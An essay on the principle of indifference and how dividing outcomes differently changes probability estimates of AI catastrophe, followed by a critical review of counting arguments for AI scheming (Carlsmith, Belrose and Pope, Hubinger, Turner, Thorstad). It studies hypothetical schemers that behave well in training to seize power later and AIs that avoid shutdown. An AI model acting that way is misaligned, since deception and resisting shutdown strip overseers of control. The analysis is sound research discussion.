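The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known example in the nineteenth century. Draw a chord, meaning a straight line between two points on a circle, at random. What is the probability that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle? If the circle has a radius of 1, the triangle's sides are √3 long, or about 1.73. A chord at distance d from the centre has length 2√(1 − d²), so it is longer than √3 exactly when d is less than 1/2. Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox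 and the Principle of Indifference*, discusses three ways to finish the calculation:

- Fix one end of the chord at a corner of the triangle, and treat all directions as equally likely. The directions cover 180 degrees, and the chord is long enough only if it runs through the triangle's 60-degree angle at that corner. The probability is 1/3.
- Fix the chord's direction, and treat all distances from the centre as equally likely. The distance can be anything from 0 to 1 and has to be less than 1/2. The probability is 1/2.
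- Treat every position of the chord's midpoint within the circle as equally likely. The midpoint has to fall within a smaller circle of radius 1/2, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

Bertrand concluded that the question was badly posed. Shackel would exclude the midpoint method because all diameters have the same midpoint, the centre, so the method gives the set of all diameters a probability of zero. However, the other two methods also give that set a probability of zero. Even if the objection succeeded, those two methods would still give different answers, 1/3 and 1/2.

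### Equal shares for AI outcomes

The same thing happens with AI. Assume, to keep the example simple, that only superhuman AI could cause a catastrophe. We could divide the future into just two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe. We could also use three outcomes: nobody builds superhuman AI, someone builds it and it goes well, or someone builds it and it causes a catastrophe. Or we could use five:

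- Nobody ever builds superhuman AI.
- People build it and keep control.
- People lose control for a time and then regain it.
- People lose control permanently but survive.
- AI drives humanity extinct.

The last two outcomes are catastrophes, because permanent disempowerment counts as one.

| Number of outcomes | Number that are catastrophes | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/2, or 50% |
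| 3 | 1 | 1/3, or 33% |
| 5 | 2 | 2/5, or 40% |

The rows all use the same information about AI. Dividing the outcomes further can produce almost any probability of catastrophe. If we divide catastrophe into nine causes, such as engineered diseases or a war that AI systems start, and count "no catastrophe" as one outcome, the probability of catastrophe is 90%. It falls to 10% if we instead list nine ways for the future to go well and count catastrophe as one outcome.

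In an online discussion of AI risk, one participant argued that all bets are off once transformative AI arrives, so humanity has a 50-50 chance of survival. Another replied with a deliberately bad argument of the same form. If all bets are off, there is no reason to favour any particular number of survivors, so every number from zero up to the population of an intergalactic civilisation is equally likely. Extinction is only one of those numbers, so its probability is almost zero, and would be about one in ten billion even if the maximum were ten billion people. The second participant also suggested giving each person an independent 50% chance of survival, which would leave about half of humanity alive and again make extinction practically impossible.

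The person who proposed 50-50 answered that a major disaster is unlikely to kill half of humanity and spare the rest. This objection is sensible, but it relies on knowledge about disasters, so it contradicts the claim that we have no basis for predicting the outcome.

Assigning equal probabilities also gives conflicting answers when the quantity is continuous. Suppose we know only that superhuman AI will take between 10 and 100 years to build, and we want the probability that it arrives within 20 years. If every arrival time is equally likely, the answer is 10/90, or 11%. But we could instead consider the speed of progress, measured as the share of the work finished each year. If the pace is constant, the speed is between 1% and 10% a year, and AI arrives within 20 years if the speed is at least 5%. If every speed is equally likely, the answer is 5/9, or 56%.

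What, then, is the case for 50%? It is strongest for a sentence like Alexander's "bloxors are greeblic". A reader who doesn't know either word could exchange the sentence for its negation without disturbing anything they know, and only 50% treats the two alike. With AI catastrophe we do know what the words mean, and we know that some claims exclude others. For example, no two of the following can be true:

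- AI will drive humanity extinct.
- AI will permanently disempower humanity but leave survivors.
- Nobody will ever build superhuman AI.

If we give each of these claims 50% out of ignorance, the probabilities add up to 150%, as with the colours of the book. A person can consistently give 50% to one of them, but then needs a reason for choosing that one.

### Whether one division is better than the others

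Defenders of the principle often reply that it applies only to the right division of outcomes. One proposal is to use the finest division available. For two tossed coins, this correctly favours the four ordered outcomes over the three possible numbers of heads. But colours have no finest division, because we can always cut a range of wavelengths into smaller ranges. Using equal ranges of wavelength doesn't help, Norton explains, because light also has a frequency, and equal ranges of wavelength are unequal ranges of frequency. AI futures have no finest division either, since we can keep splitting "extinction" by cause, by year, by day and so on.

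Even when there are only a few possibilities, two equally good divisions can conflict. Norton imagines a diamond-shaped board of 13 squares, with rows of one, three, five, three and one. Someone has chosen a square, and we don't know how. If the five rows are equally likely, the single squares at the top and bottom each have a probability of 1/5. Both are in the middle column, so that column has a probability of at least 2/5. But if the five columns are equally likely, the middle column has a probability of only 1/5. Turning the board by 90 degrees exchanges the rows and the columns, so we have no reason to prefer one division to the other. Using the 13 individual squares instead would still require a reason to ignore the symmetry between rows and columns.

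Another proposal is to follow the causal order of events. First, someone either builds superhuman AI or doesn't. If they do, it either goes well or causes a catastrophe. With equal probabilities at each step, the chance of catastrophe is 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4. But this number depends on how many steps we describe. If we add a step at which people either stop the AI in time or fail to, the answer falls to 1/8. Causal order gives the right answer for two coins because we know that each toss is fair, and nobody knows anything similar about the steps towards an AI catastrophe.

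We could also require the outcomes to be natural kinds, meaning categories that match real divisions in the world, as the chemical elements do. This would explain what is wrong with "red or not red", because "not red" mixes many colours. It would also rule out "catastrophe or no catastrophe", since "no catastrophe" covers everything from a world without advanced AI to one in which AI cures every disease. But "superhuman AI goes well" is nearly as mixed, so the three-way division does little better. The requirement doesn't settle the cube factory problem either, because length, area and volume are all natural physical quantities. Schwarz describes the underlying difficulty as explaining which similarities between propositions justify giving them equal probability.

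The statisticians Robert Kass and Larry Wasserman recommend using scientific judgment to choose a level of detail that is meaningful for the problem. This is reasonable, but people who disagree about AI will also disagree about which details are meaningful. Norton doubts that any feature of a description could make it the only one to which the principle applies. He adds that even if such a feature existed, the paradoxes would return for anyone who didn't know about it.

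Averaging the answers from different divisions doesn't avoid the choice, because we still have to decide which divisions to include. The average of 1/2, 1/3 and 2/5 is about 41%, but including the 1/4 from the two causal steps lowers it to 37%. Shackel calls this approach "meta-indifference" and shows that it leads to a regress. There are infinitely many ways to assign probabilities to Bertrand's chords, and the many ways to spread equal weight over those assignments give conflicting answers.

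### Jaynes and the use of symmetry

The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought that Bertrand's question had a single answer. His argument, from a 1973 paper that Shackel discusses, has three steps:

1. Assume that the question has a definite answer even though it leaves many details out.
2. The question doesn't specify the circle's size or position, so the answer can't depend on either.
3. Only one distribution of chords meets this condition. It makes all distances from the centre equally likely, so the probability is 1/2.

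Jaynes pictured someone tossing straws onto a circle, and for that process a probability of 1/2 is correct. Shackel objects that Jaynes solved only this version of the problem. A straw that crosses two overlapping circles makes a chord in both, and Jaynes used this connection to derive his answer. Bertrand asked about a chord in one circle and didn't mention it.

In 1994, Louis Marinoff also tried to rescue the principle by specifying the process. He argued that Bertrand had treated several questions as one, though each had its own method of drawing chords and its own answer. But van Fraassen had already pointed out that if someone has to tell us which outcomes are equally likely, we no longer need the principle, which was supposed to supply that information when nobody could.

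Jaynes also applied symmetry to units of measurement. If we know nothing about how long a process takes, he reasoned, our probabilities should have the same form in minutes as in seconds. Time ranges with the same ratio between their endpoints then get equal probabilities, so 10 to 20 years is as likely as 20 to 40. If we assume superhuman AI will arrive between 10 and 100 years from now, the chance that it arrives within 20 years is log 2 / log 10, or about 30%. We get the same answer whether we start from arrival times or speeds, which removes the conflict between 11% and 56%.

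This is an improvement, but the result still depends on the limits. If the earliest possible arrival is 5 years away instead of 10, the chance of arrival within 20 years rises to 46%. Norton also objects that a person using minutes and a person using seconds know how their units are related, so they are not in exactly the same state of knowledge. Ignoring this difference may be reasonable, but the symmetry doesn't require it.

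Symmetry would justify a 50% probability of AI catastrophe only if we could swap catastrophe and its absence without changing anything else we know, as we can with heads and tails. We can't do this with catastrophe because we already know a great deal about what humans need to survive and why companies are building AI.

### White on misjudged symmetry

The philosopher Roger White blames the paradoxes on mistakes about evidence. He calls two claims evidentially symmetric if a person's evidence supports neither more than the other, and holds that such claims deserve equal probability. His defence can use the cube factory:

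1. The evidence seems to support a side of 0 to 1 foot and a side of 1 to 2 feet equally.
2. It also seems to support a face area of 0 to 1 square foot and one of 1 to 2 square feet equally.
3. A side of 0 to 1 foot and a face area of 0 to 1 square foot are the same event.
4. The evidence must therefore support a side of 1 to 2 feet and a face area of 1 to 2 square feet equally.

This conclusion is absurd, because a side of 1 to 2 feet allows any face area from 1 to 4 square feet. The argument so far has not used numerical probabilities, so White concludes that one of the judgments of symmetry is mistaken, rather than the principle.

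*Impermissive Bayesianism* argues that White's defence fails. If the defence succeeds, the principle is consistent but hard to use, because a person can believe that the evidence is balanced and be wrong. Saying "I know of no reason to favour either side" about AI catastrophe doesn't show that the evidence is balanced, so it doesn't by itself justify a probability of 50%.

Making the principle more precise doesn't remove this difficulty. Swanson (2024), in *The Principles of Probability*, points out that ordinary probability theory has no rigorous version of the principle, and develops a formal logic that includes one. But to use such a logic, we would still have to write down what we know about AI, and people would disagree about what to write.

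### Pettigrew's argument from accuracy

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Accuracy, Risk, and the Principle of Indifference*, argues for equal probabilities from the aim of having accurate beliefs:

1. A person's credences should be as close as possible to the truth, as measured by a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score.
2. Without evidence, a person should choose the credences whose worst possible score is least bad.
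3. For any given set of possible states of the world, only equal credences meet this condition.

With two outcomes, a 50% credence in catastrophe has a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. A 10% credence scores 0.01 if there is no catastrophe but 0.81 if there is one, and a 90% credence scores the reverse. A 50% credence is therefore the cautious choice, in the sense of avoiding large prediction errors rather than protecting people from AI.

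The theorem doesn't determine which outcomes to include. If we score our credences in the three outcomes "no superhuman AI", "superhuman AI goes well" and "superhuman AI causes a catastrophe", the same argument leads to 1/3 for catastrophe. *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011) states the result relative to an "agenda", the set of propositions about which the person has credences. Two people with different agendas can both follow Pettigrew's argument and assign different probabilities to an AI catastrophe.

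Considering only the worst case is also a strange policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares a guaranteed £2 with a bet that pays £1 if the number of stars is even and £1,000,000 if it is odd. Nearly everyone would prefer the bet, but someone who looks only at the worst case has to take the £2.

A more serious problem is that equal credences can make it impossible to learn from experience (Myrvold 2017, *Learning is a Risky Business*). Suppose companies will release three AI systems, and each will turn out to be safe or dangerous. There are eight possible sequences, so equal credences give each a probability of 1/8. After two safe releases, only safe-safe-safe and safe-safe-dangerous remain, and they are equally likely, so the third system still has a 50% chance of being safe. In a longer series, the next system's chance of being safe would still be 50% even after a thousand safe releases.

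We can avoid this by treating each possible number of dangerous systems (zero, one, two or three) as equally likely, and splitting each number's probability equally among its sequences. Safe-safe-safe then gets 1/4 and safe-safe-dangerous gets 1/12, so after two safe releases the chance that the third is safe is 3/4. Both calculations use the principle of indifference, but only in this one do earlier releases change the probability that the next is safe, so the choice of how to divide the outcomes also affects how a person responds to later evidence.

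In *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, Pettigrew (2022) changed his position and now holds that equal credences are permissible, even though they sometimes prevent learning, but not required. Schwarz explains in *Pettigrew on epistemic risk and the demands of rationality* that, on this view, people can rationally start with different credences because they have different attitudes to the risk of being wrong. Someone who starts at 50% therefore can't use Pettigrew's argument to show that starting at 10% is irrational.

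### Ignorance without a number

Norton thinks the principle of indifference is correct, and that the paradoxes come from assuming that ignorance must take the form of a probability. In his view, a completely ignorant person should have the same degree of belief, I, in every claim that logic doesn't settle. So "red", "not red" and "red or blue" all get I. This degree of belief can't be a probability. The probabilities of "red" and "not red" would have to add up to 1, which makes I equal to 1/2. The probability of "red or blue" would have to be the sum of the probabilities of "red" and "blue", which makes I equal to 2I, and therefore to 0.

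Norton's proposal gives the same result however the outcomes are divided, because splitting or combining them always gives I again. But it is almost uninformative about AI, since extinction, catastrophe and no catastrophe all receive the same degree of belief. Eva argues that this is irrational, using an example about the areas of the cubes. In a similar example about AI, one bet pays $1,000,000 if AI causes extinction, and another pays the same amount if AI causes extinction or permanently disempowers the survivors. The second bet wins whenever the first does, and could win in other cases too. Yet a person who is equally confident in both claims wouldn't pay even a cent to exchange the first bet for the second. A defender of Norton could reply that equal support from evidence needn't mean equal willingness to bet, but then people can no longer use I to decide how to act.

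Eva therefore proposes that a person without evidence should not compare how likely the outcomes of a partition are. Such a person doesn't consider catastrophe more likely than no catastrophe, less likely, or equally likely. Eva adds the mild condition that anyone at least as confident in claim A as in claim B should also be at least as confident that B is false as that A is false. He then proves that a person with no evidence should be more confident in one claim than another only when logic requires it.

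This version also holds however the outcomes are divided, and it gives a sensible result for the two bets. Extinction by AI is one kind of AI catastrophe, so a person should be more confident in catastrophe than in extinction. But this version provides no baseline for judging whether a 10% or a 90% estimate of catastrophe is too high or too low.

Eva says a person can start from this state and still learn. Suppose either all the marbles in an urn are green or only a tenth are, and someone draws a green one. Eva thinks the person should now consider it more likely than not that all the marbles are green, because a green draw is ten times as likely if they are. In terms of probability, though, this conclusion follows only if the person's prior that all are green was above 1/11, or about 9%. Likewise, suppose some evidence is ten times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that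 isn't. Someone who concludes from it that catastrophe is more likely than not must already have put the chance above about 9%, and ignorance alone doesn't justify that.

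## Counting the goals an AI might have

Some arguments for high estimates of AI risk also assign equal probabilities, but to the goals an AI could have instead of to outcomes for humanity. These are counting arguments, which conclude that something is likely because more of the possibilities lead to it. For example, most lottery tickets lose, so any particular ticket will probably lose. That reasoning works because the draw gives every ticket the same chance. A counting argument about AI works only if training comes close enough to giving every possible goal the same chance.

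In its general form, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A superintelligent AI will have some goal out of an enormous range of possible goals.
2. Humanity would survive under only a tiny share of those goals.
3. We have no good reason to think that training strongly favours goals in that share.
4. The AI will therefore probably have a goal that leads to human extinction.

Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, finds this reasoning throughout Yudkowsky's writing. In one passage, Yudkowsky considers all the minds that someone could describe in a trillion bits or less. A claim that at least one of them has some property has about two to the trillionth power chances to be true. Gyges accepts this as an argument that dangerous AI is possible. But a space that large also contains minds devoted to protecting humanity, so we can't infer from its size which kind people will build.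 Gyges also quotes a much stronger prediction, that an advanced AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". Gyges thinks this makes sense only if we imagine drawing a mind at random.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise. Almost every arrangement of car parts fails to make a car, but factories still build cars because they don't arrange the parts at random. Carlsmith, who credits the example to Ben Garfinkel, concludes that a counting argument also needs a reason to think our power to select an AI's goals will be too weak.

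### Carlsmith's argument about scheming

The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith tried to supply such a reason in *Scheming AIs* (2023). An AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, developers score the model's behaviour, and an algorithm called stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adjusts the parameters in small steps to raise the score, or reward. A schemer is a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs.

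Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, the period over which they measure its reward. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of model that could earn a high reward:

| Kind of model | What it wants | Why it collects coins |
|---|---|---|
| Training saint | Gold coins during the episode | It wants the coins |
| Model with a misgeneralized goal | Something that nearly always comes with the coins, such as shiny discs | Pursuing its goal also produces coins |
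| Reward seeker | The reward itself | Coins bring reward |
| Schemer | Almost anything in the long run, such as as many paperclips as possible | Good behaviour helps it keep its goal and gain power later |

What Carlsmith calls the "strict counting argument" compares these models:

1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn a high reward.
2. A schemer can earn a high reward with any of a very wide range of long-term goals, provided that scheming is a good way to pursue them.
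3. So there are more schemers than non-schemers among the models that earn a high reward.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect SGD to produce a schemer.

This argument improves on the general one because it starts from the premise that training will find a model with a high reward. It is also narrower. The probability of scheming is not the same as the probability of catastrophe, because a schemer might fail to take over and a model that isn't a schemer might still be dangerous.

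We can write the step from the third line to the fourth as a calculation:

odds of a schemer = (number of schemers ÷ number of non-schemers) × (average chance that training produces a given schemer ÷ average chance that it produces a given non-schemer)

Counting gives us only the first ratio. The strict argument also needs the second ratio to be close to 1, as it would be if training picked at random among the models that get high reward. Carlsmith doubts that random selection is a good approximation of training, because the four kinds of model differ in ways that could affect training.

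In an example with invented numbers, Carlsmith supposes that there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every goal of any other kind. A random choice would then favour schemers by 2^100 to 1. But if each step of SGD can at least halve the range of goals, 100 steps are enough to overcome those odds, and as he understands it, a very large training run may take more than a million steps.

More training steps make scheming less likely only if something about them favours non-schemers. If schemers and non-schemers earn the same reward and training affects them in the same way in every other respect, even a million steps won't change the odds. Carlsmith thinks there may be a relevant difference, because a schemer has to use some of its computation to work out how to deceive people. He considers this disadvantage an important source of hope.

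He also compares the problem to guessing where Bob went for dinner. In a later discussion, he supposed that the city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If every restaurant is equally likely, the chance that Bob ate Chinese food is 1,000 in 1,101, or 91%. If every cuisine is equally likely, it is 33%. This is partition dependence again, with individual models in place of restaurants and kinds of model in place of cuisines. Bob's tastes could matter more than either calculation.

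For these reasons, Carlsmith relies on a weaker "hazy counting argument". There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn a high reward, so unless someone can give a good reason why training would avoid them all, scheming deserves substantial probability. The number of ways affects this probability but doesn't determine it. Carlsmith would give less weight to the idea that a model behaves well because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises, since that requires one very particular goal.

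He admits that this argument is informal and unprincipled. He also worries that scheming may seem plausible to him mainly because people around him take it seriously.

Carlsmith put the overall probability of scheming at about 25% for a model that is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, and is trained with standard methods on long, varied, real-world tasks. In *Summing up "Scheming AIs" (Section 5)*, he writes that a fairly large part of the case for expecting schemers depends on some version of the counting argument. If that argument fails, the 25% estimate loses much of its support.

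### The overfitting parallel

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope think it does fail. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, apply the same reasoning to a question that researchers have already settled. A neural network overfits when it matches its training examples but does badly on new ones. Their parallel argument is:

1. A network that does well on new examples has to compute a fairly specific function.
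2. A network that overfits can do almost anything on new examples.
3. So there are more networks that overfit than networks that generalize.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect SGD to produce a network that overfits.

Belrose and Pope consider a network that learns to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, and the network trains on only 992 pairs. A function that matches the training examples could give any of the 19,999 sums for each remaining pair, and only one of them is right, so about 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 different functions match all the training examples. The share of these functions that also gets more than half of the new problems right was too small for Belrose and Pope's software to calculate. By this count, the network has practically no chance of learning to add, but networks did learn it in the experiment.

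Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples, so they don't generalize merely because such functions are out of reach. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by deliberately training networks to do badly on new examples. These networks matched their training data almost perfectly and did little better than chance on anything else. Many had parameters close to those of a network from ordinary training that got 98.5% of new examples right, so SGD found the good network even though there were bad ones nearby.

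Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference. They argue that it works for the faces of a die only because people design dice to land on each face equally often. If we applied it to every orientation a die could have in space, we would expect dice to come to rest on their corners. Counting models has the same weakness unless we know that training is equally likely to produce each one.

Belrose and Pope also consider a way to keep the counting argument for scheming while rejecting the one for overfitting. The philosopher Michael Huemer proposes applying the principle of indifference only to the variables that explain the others. If a model's goals explain its behaviour, we could count goals but not behaviours. Belrose and Pope reply that a goal is just a summary of how a system behaves, and that a network learns a collection of habits for different situations. Carlsmith answers that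 human goals often do explain behaviour, as when someone buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there. His answer gets stronger the more future AI systems plan as people do.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming is perhaps 0.1% or less. The overfitting parallel can't establish such a low figure, which in odds is 333 times lower than Carlsmith's 25%, a difference of 8.4 bits. If the counting argument is worthless, someone who gives it up should return to the estimate they would have had without it, and would need separate evidence to go lower. Belrose and Pope do offer some. For example, they note that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, while a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices subtle signs that it could escape. This kind of evidence bears directly on which models training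 favours, so its relevance doesn't depend on the counting argument.

### How much the overfitting case proves

Carlsmith replied that giving overfitting a substantial probability was reasonable before the evidence came in. Many researchers did expect it. A popular 2006 textbook, for example, used curves that pass through every data point to show how a model with too many parameters goes wrong. Reasonable estimates made in ignorance will sometimes turn out badly, and we can't infer from this one failure how likely scheming is.

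Carlsmith returned to the example of Bob. Suppose Bob's city has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and we learn that he spent an afternoon playing golf. The number of cinemas was a poor guide to how he spent that afternoon, but Carlsmith doubts that this should change our guess about his dinner very much.

A single afternoon is weak evidence. But counting functions gives the wrong prediction for addition, image recognition and nearly everything else people use neural networks to do. If predicting by number had been wrong about Bob in hundreds of different choices, we would stop relying on it and move our estimate from 91% towards 33%. That is a large change, but it wouldn't show that Bob dislikes Chinese food.

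Carlsmith argues that to reach that further conclusion, a critic has to name the property that makes SGD favour networks that generalize, and then show that schemers lack it. The property might be behaving consistently in training and afterwards, but a schemer is consistent in one sense, because it pursues the same long-term goal throughout. The property might instead be simplicity, but some people think schemers have simpler goals than well-behaved models do.

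Carlsmith also asked what should replace indifference. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer and we know nothing else, a probability of about one in a thousand for any particular resident seems sensible, even though nobody designed the town, as they would a die, to make the outcomes equally likely. Belrose and Pope's essay doesn't explain why equal probabilities seem right there and wrong for AI goals. Part of the answer may be that no way of dividing a space of goals is as obvious as dividing a town into residents.

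### Counting programs instead of behaviours

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, agrees that counting functions is a mistake. He thinks researchers should count programs, or settings of a network's parameters, because many different programs can behave exactly the same way.

Suppose a program has 1,000 bits of memory. A general rule for addition takes up 100 bits, and the other 900 can hold anything without affecting the answers, so 2^900 programs contain the rule. Memorising the training examples takes 600 bits, which leaves 400 free, so only 2^400 programs memorise them, even if we include every possible way of answering new problems. Programs with the rule therefore outnumber programs that memorise by a factor of 2^500. Counting programs this way favours generalization, so the parallel with overfitting is no longer a reason to reject counting in general.

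The corrected count favours schemers only if the machinery for scheming takes fewer bits to specify than the goal that developers intend. Suppose the intended goal takes 50 bits. A schemer can have almost any goal, so those 50 bits are free to vary. But a schemer also needs machinery to work out that good behaviour in training serves its goal. If that machinery takes 30 bits, schemers outnumber well-behaved models by 2^20, or about a million to one. If it takes 70 bits, well-behaved models outnumber schemers by the same factor.

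Pope thinks relatively few parameter settings would produce the machinery for scheming. He imagines an image generator that secretly draws a llama and deletes it before drawing what the user asked for. There are a great many possible llamas, so someone counting carelessly would conclude that most image generators do this. But drawing any llama requires particular parameters, and far more networks do nothing meaningful at that stage. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay disagrees about scheming, arguing that anyone worried about superhuman AI already assumes a system that can plan and deceive, so most of the machinery is there whether or not the system schemes.

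Nobody can settle this with a calculation yet. Hubinger himself says that researchers don't understand the parameter space of neural networks well enough to run the count effectively. Belrose adds that the right version would use the probabilities with which training sets the initial parameters. That calculation would rely on facts about how people build networks, so she wouldn't call it a counting argument.

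Alexander Turner, an AI researcher who read a draft of the essay, wrote in a memo that a repaired argument would need to estimate how much of parameter space leads to scheming, accounting for the symmetries of the network's design and all the ways to implement the same behaviour. Such an estimate would be meaningful because there is some evidence that the share of parameter space a function occupies approximates the chance that SGD will find it. But anyone who could make this estimate for future systems could probably also make basic advances in the theory of how networks generalize. Turner thinks the existing arguments provide almost no evidence that ordinary training will produce schemers. He still worries about people deliberately building autonomous agents, governments misusing AI, and competition pushing companies to hand over decisions.

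### Theorems about "most" reward functions

Turner had earlier worked on the best-known attempt to count goals rigorously. In 2021, he and his colleagues proved theorems about AI systems that choose the best policy for a given reward function, a rule that assigns a reward to each state of the world. They showed that for most reward functions, the best policy keeps options open. People often cite this as proof that advanced AI will seek power.

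"Most" has a special meaning here, which Thorstad (2026) explains in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. We rearrange a reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way. An action is best for "most" reward functions if, whatever rewards we start with, at least as many of these rearrangements favour it as favour the alternative.

For example, suppose an AI can shut down permanently or move to any one of three working states and stay there. The rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them. In the other 18, or 75%, the AI does better by avoiding shutdown. With nine working states, the figure would be 90%.

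The theorems define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the AI's current state, R(s) is its reward in that state, and V(s) is the most reward it can collect from then on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the AI values later rewards compared with immediate ones, and E is the average over the reward functions we consider possible. Suppose the rewards are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the AI can move to only one state and must stay there, its power is 1/2. If it can choose among three such states, its power is 3/4, because the best of three random rewards is usually higher than a single one.

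The mathematics is correct, but Thorstad argues that it doesn't support the conclusion people draw from it. An AI that wants to save whales has more power, in this sense, when it is better able to save whales. The claim that an AI would avoid shutdown is also much weaker than the claim that it would disempower humanity. Most people would find extra money useful, but few rob banks, because they also care about other things.

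Thorstad also shows how easily the count changes by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that the AI can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that entering it is best for most reward functions. With three working states and 12 states in Dreamland, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 80% of the arrangements. Defenders of the theorem could accept this, in which case developers have an easy way to make an AI harmless. Or they could object that the AI would see all the sheep-counting states as practically the same. That objection is reasonable, but defenders who make it give up the idea that more states make a choice more likely, which they needed to argue that an AI would avoid shutdown.

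His third objection is that rearranging rewards gives weak evidence about the AI that developers will build. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. If we shuffled his values among those four actions, helping would come first in only a quarter of the arrangements. He is still very unlikely to commit a crime, and adding more crimes to the list wouldn't make him more dangerous. A process also shapes an AI's values. Thorstad assumes that this process will work at least moderately well, but people who worry about scheming dispute that assumption.

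Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, points out that power-seeking theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design an AI, so they show at most that designers need to use some judgment. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who asked which aims we can expect an AI to have if we assume very little about its desires. By Thorstad's account, the only ones are keeping options open, preserving its current goals and leaving less of the future to chance. Gallow also argues that disempowering humanity might close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

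Turner no longer defends using his theorems to draw conclusions about trained AI systems. He has jokingly described the counting arguments in two of his own papers as irrelevant.

### Whether almost every measure makes friendly goals rare

The space of possible goals may be infinite, so we can't always count its members. We need a measure, a rule that assigns a size to each part of the space. Participants in an online exchange in May 2026 debated whether the choice of measure makes any practical difference. The opening post compared counting arguments to maps. Greenland looks almost as big as Africa on a Mercator map, and friendly goals might likewise look rare only because of how we chose to draw the space. The post also used Bertrand's paradox about random chords of a circle to show that "random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies a process.

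One strong reply, from a commenter, is that friendly goals are rare under almost every measure, even though we may not know which measure is right. Of all the possible parameter settings of an enormous neural network, some would produce a superintelligence, and a tiny fraction of those would be friendly to humans. To make friendliness likely, we would have to build a lot of specific information about human values into the measure.

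The post's author objected that "almost all measures" is itself a count, which needs a measure over measures. This is correct, but it doesn't fully answer the commenter. Even without a theory of measures, nearly everyone would think it unlikely that a superintelligence would devote itself to making one particular kind of cartoon character, because an outcome that specific needs something to bring it about.

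The author's better reply was an analogy with animals. Of all the possible DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a vanishingly small share would produce one with legs. Yet legs are common among intelligent animals on Earth because evolution repeatedly favoured them. Nobody knows how hard it is to design a training process that favours leaving humans alive as evolution favoured legs.

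Gyges makes a similar comparison with creationist arguments, which put the chance of a working protein at figures such as one in 10^77 and conclude that evolution is impossible. Those calculations assume that the whole protein appears at once. Evolution instead modifies proteins that already work. The proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% alike, so one can fairly easily evolve from the other. AI developers also start from earlier systems and human-produced data, and they can study each system before building the next.

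Both comparisons show that something rare in a space of possibilities can be a common result of selection, but not that training selects for human survival. Evolution favoured legs because they helped animals survive and reproduce, whereas training favours whatever earns reward, which includes schemers.

The commenter accepted that a network's chance of being friendly comes almost entirely from training, and illustrated this with what they called the first numbers that came to mind. A random superintelligent network might have a 1 in 10^9,999 chance of being friendly. Learning from a large body of human data might raise that to about 20%, and further training might raise it to 50%. Going from the first figure to 20% takes about 33,000 bits of evidence. Someone who thinks training can supply that much can't treat the rarity of friendly networks among random ones as a serious obstacle. Their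 final estimate depends almost entirely on what they believe about training, and a person who started at 1 in 10^5,000 could reach the same 50% with slightly different assumptions about it.

### What trained systems have learned so far

Experiments with simple AI systems show training going wrong in recognisable ways. Researchers trained one system on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The system learned to go right rather than to seek the coin. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay points out that moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem. The system learned the intended rule, even though astronomically many strange rules would also have matched those altered episodes. Thorstad describes another system that learned to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

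These mistakes are evidence against the idea that training produces a random one of the goals that fit its data, because "go right" and "collect keys" are both close to what the developers wanted. But neither system understood that it was in training, so neither could have been a schemer, and the experiments don't show how a system that does understand this would behave.

Language models understand a great deal about people and about their own situation. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by then an old OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This counts against the old fear that an AI would be too literal-minded to see what people mean by an instruction. It is very weak evidence about scheming, because a scheming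 AI that understood the question would have given the same answer.

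## Maximum entropy and simplicity as rules for ignorance

Equal probabilities suit someone who knows nothing relevant to a question, but most people know something. For instance, a person may have good reason to think that superhuman AI is very likely to arrive, but no idea what would happen next. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed that such a person should choose the most spread-out probability distribution that fits what they know, meaning the one with the highest entropy. Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, called this distribution "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". If the rule worked for AI, a critic could call an estimate overconfident whenever it was less spread out than the available knowledge allowed.

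### Entropy and Jaynes's die

The entropy of a distribution is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i and the sum covers all the outcomes. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0, a fair coin has 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits. For a given number of outcomes, entropy is highest when they are all equally likely, so a person with no other information gets the same answer from maximum entropy as from the principle of indifference.

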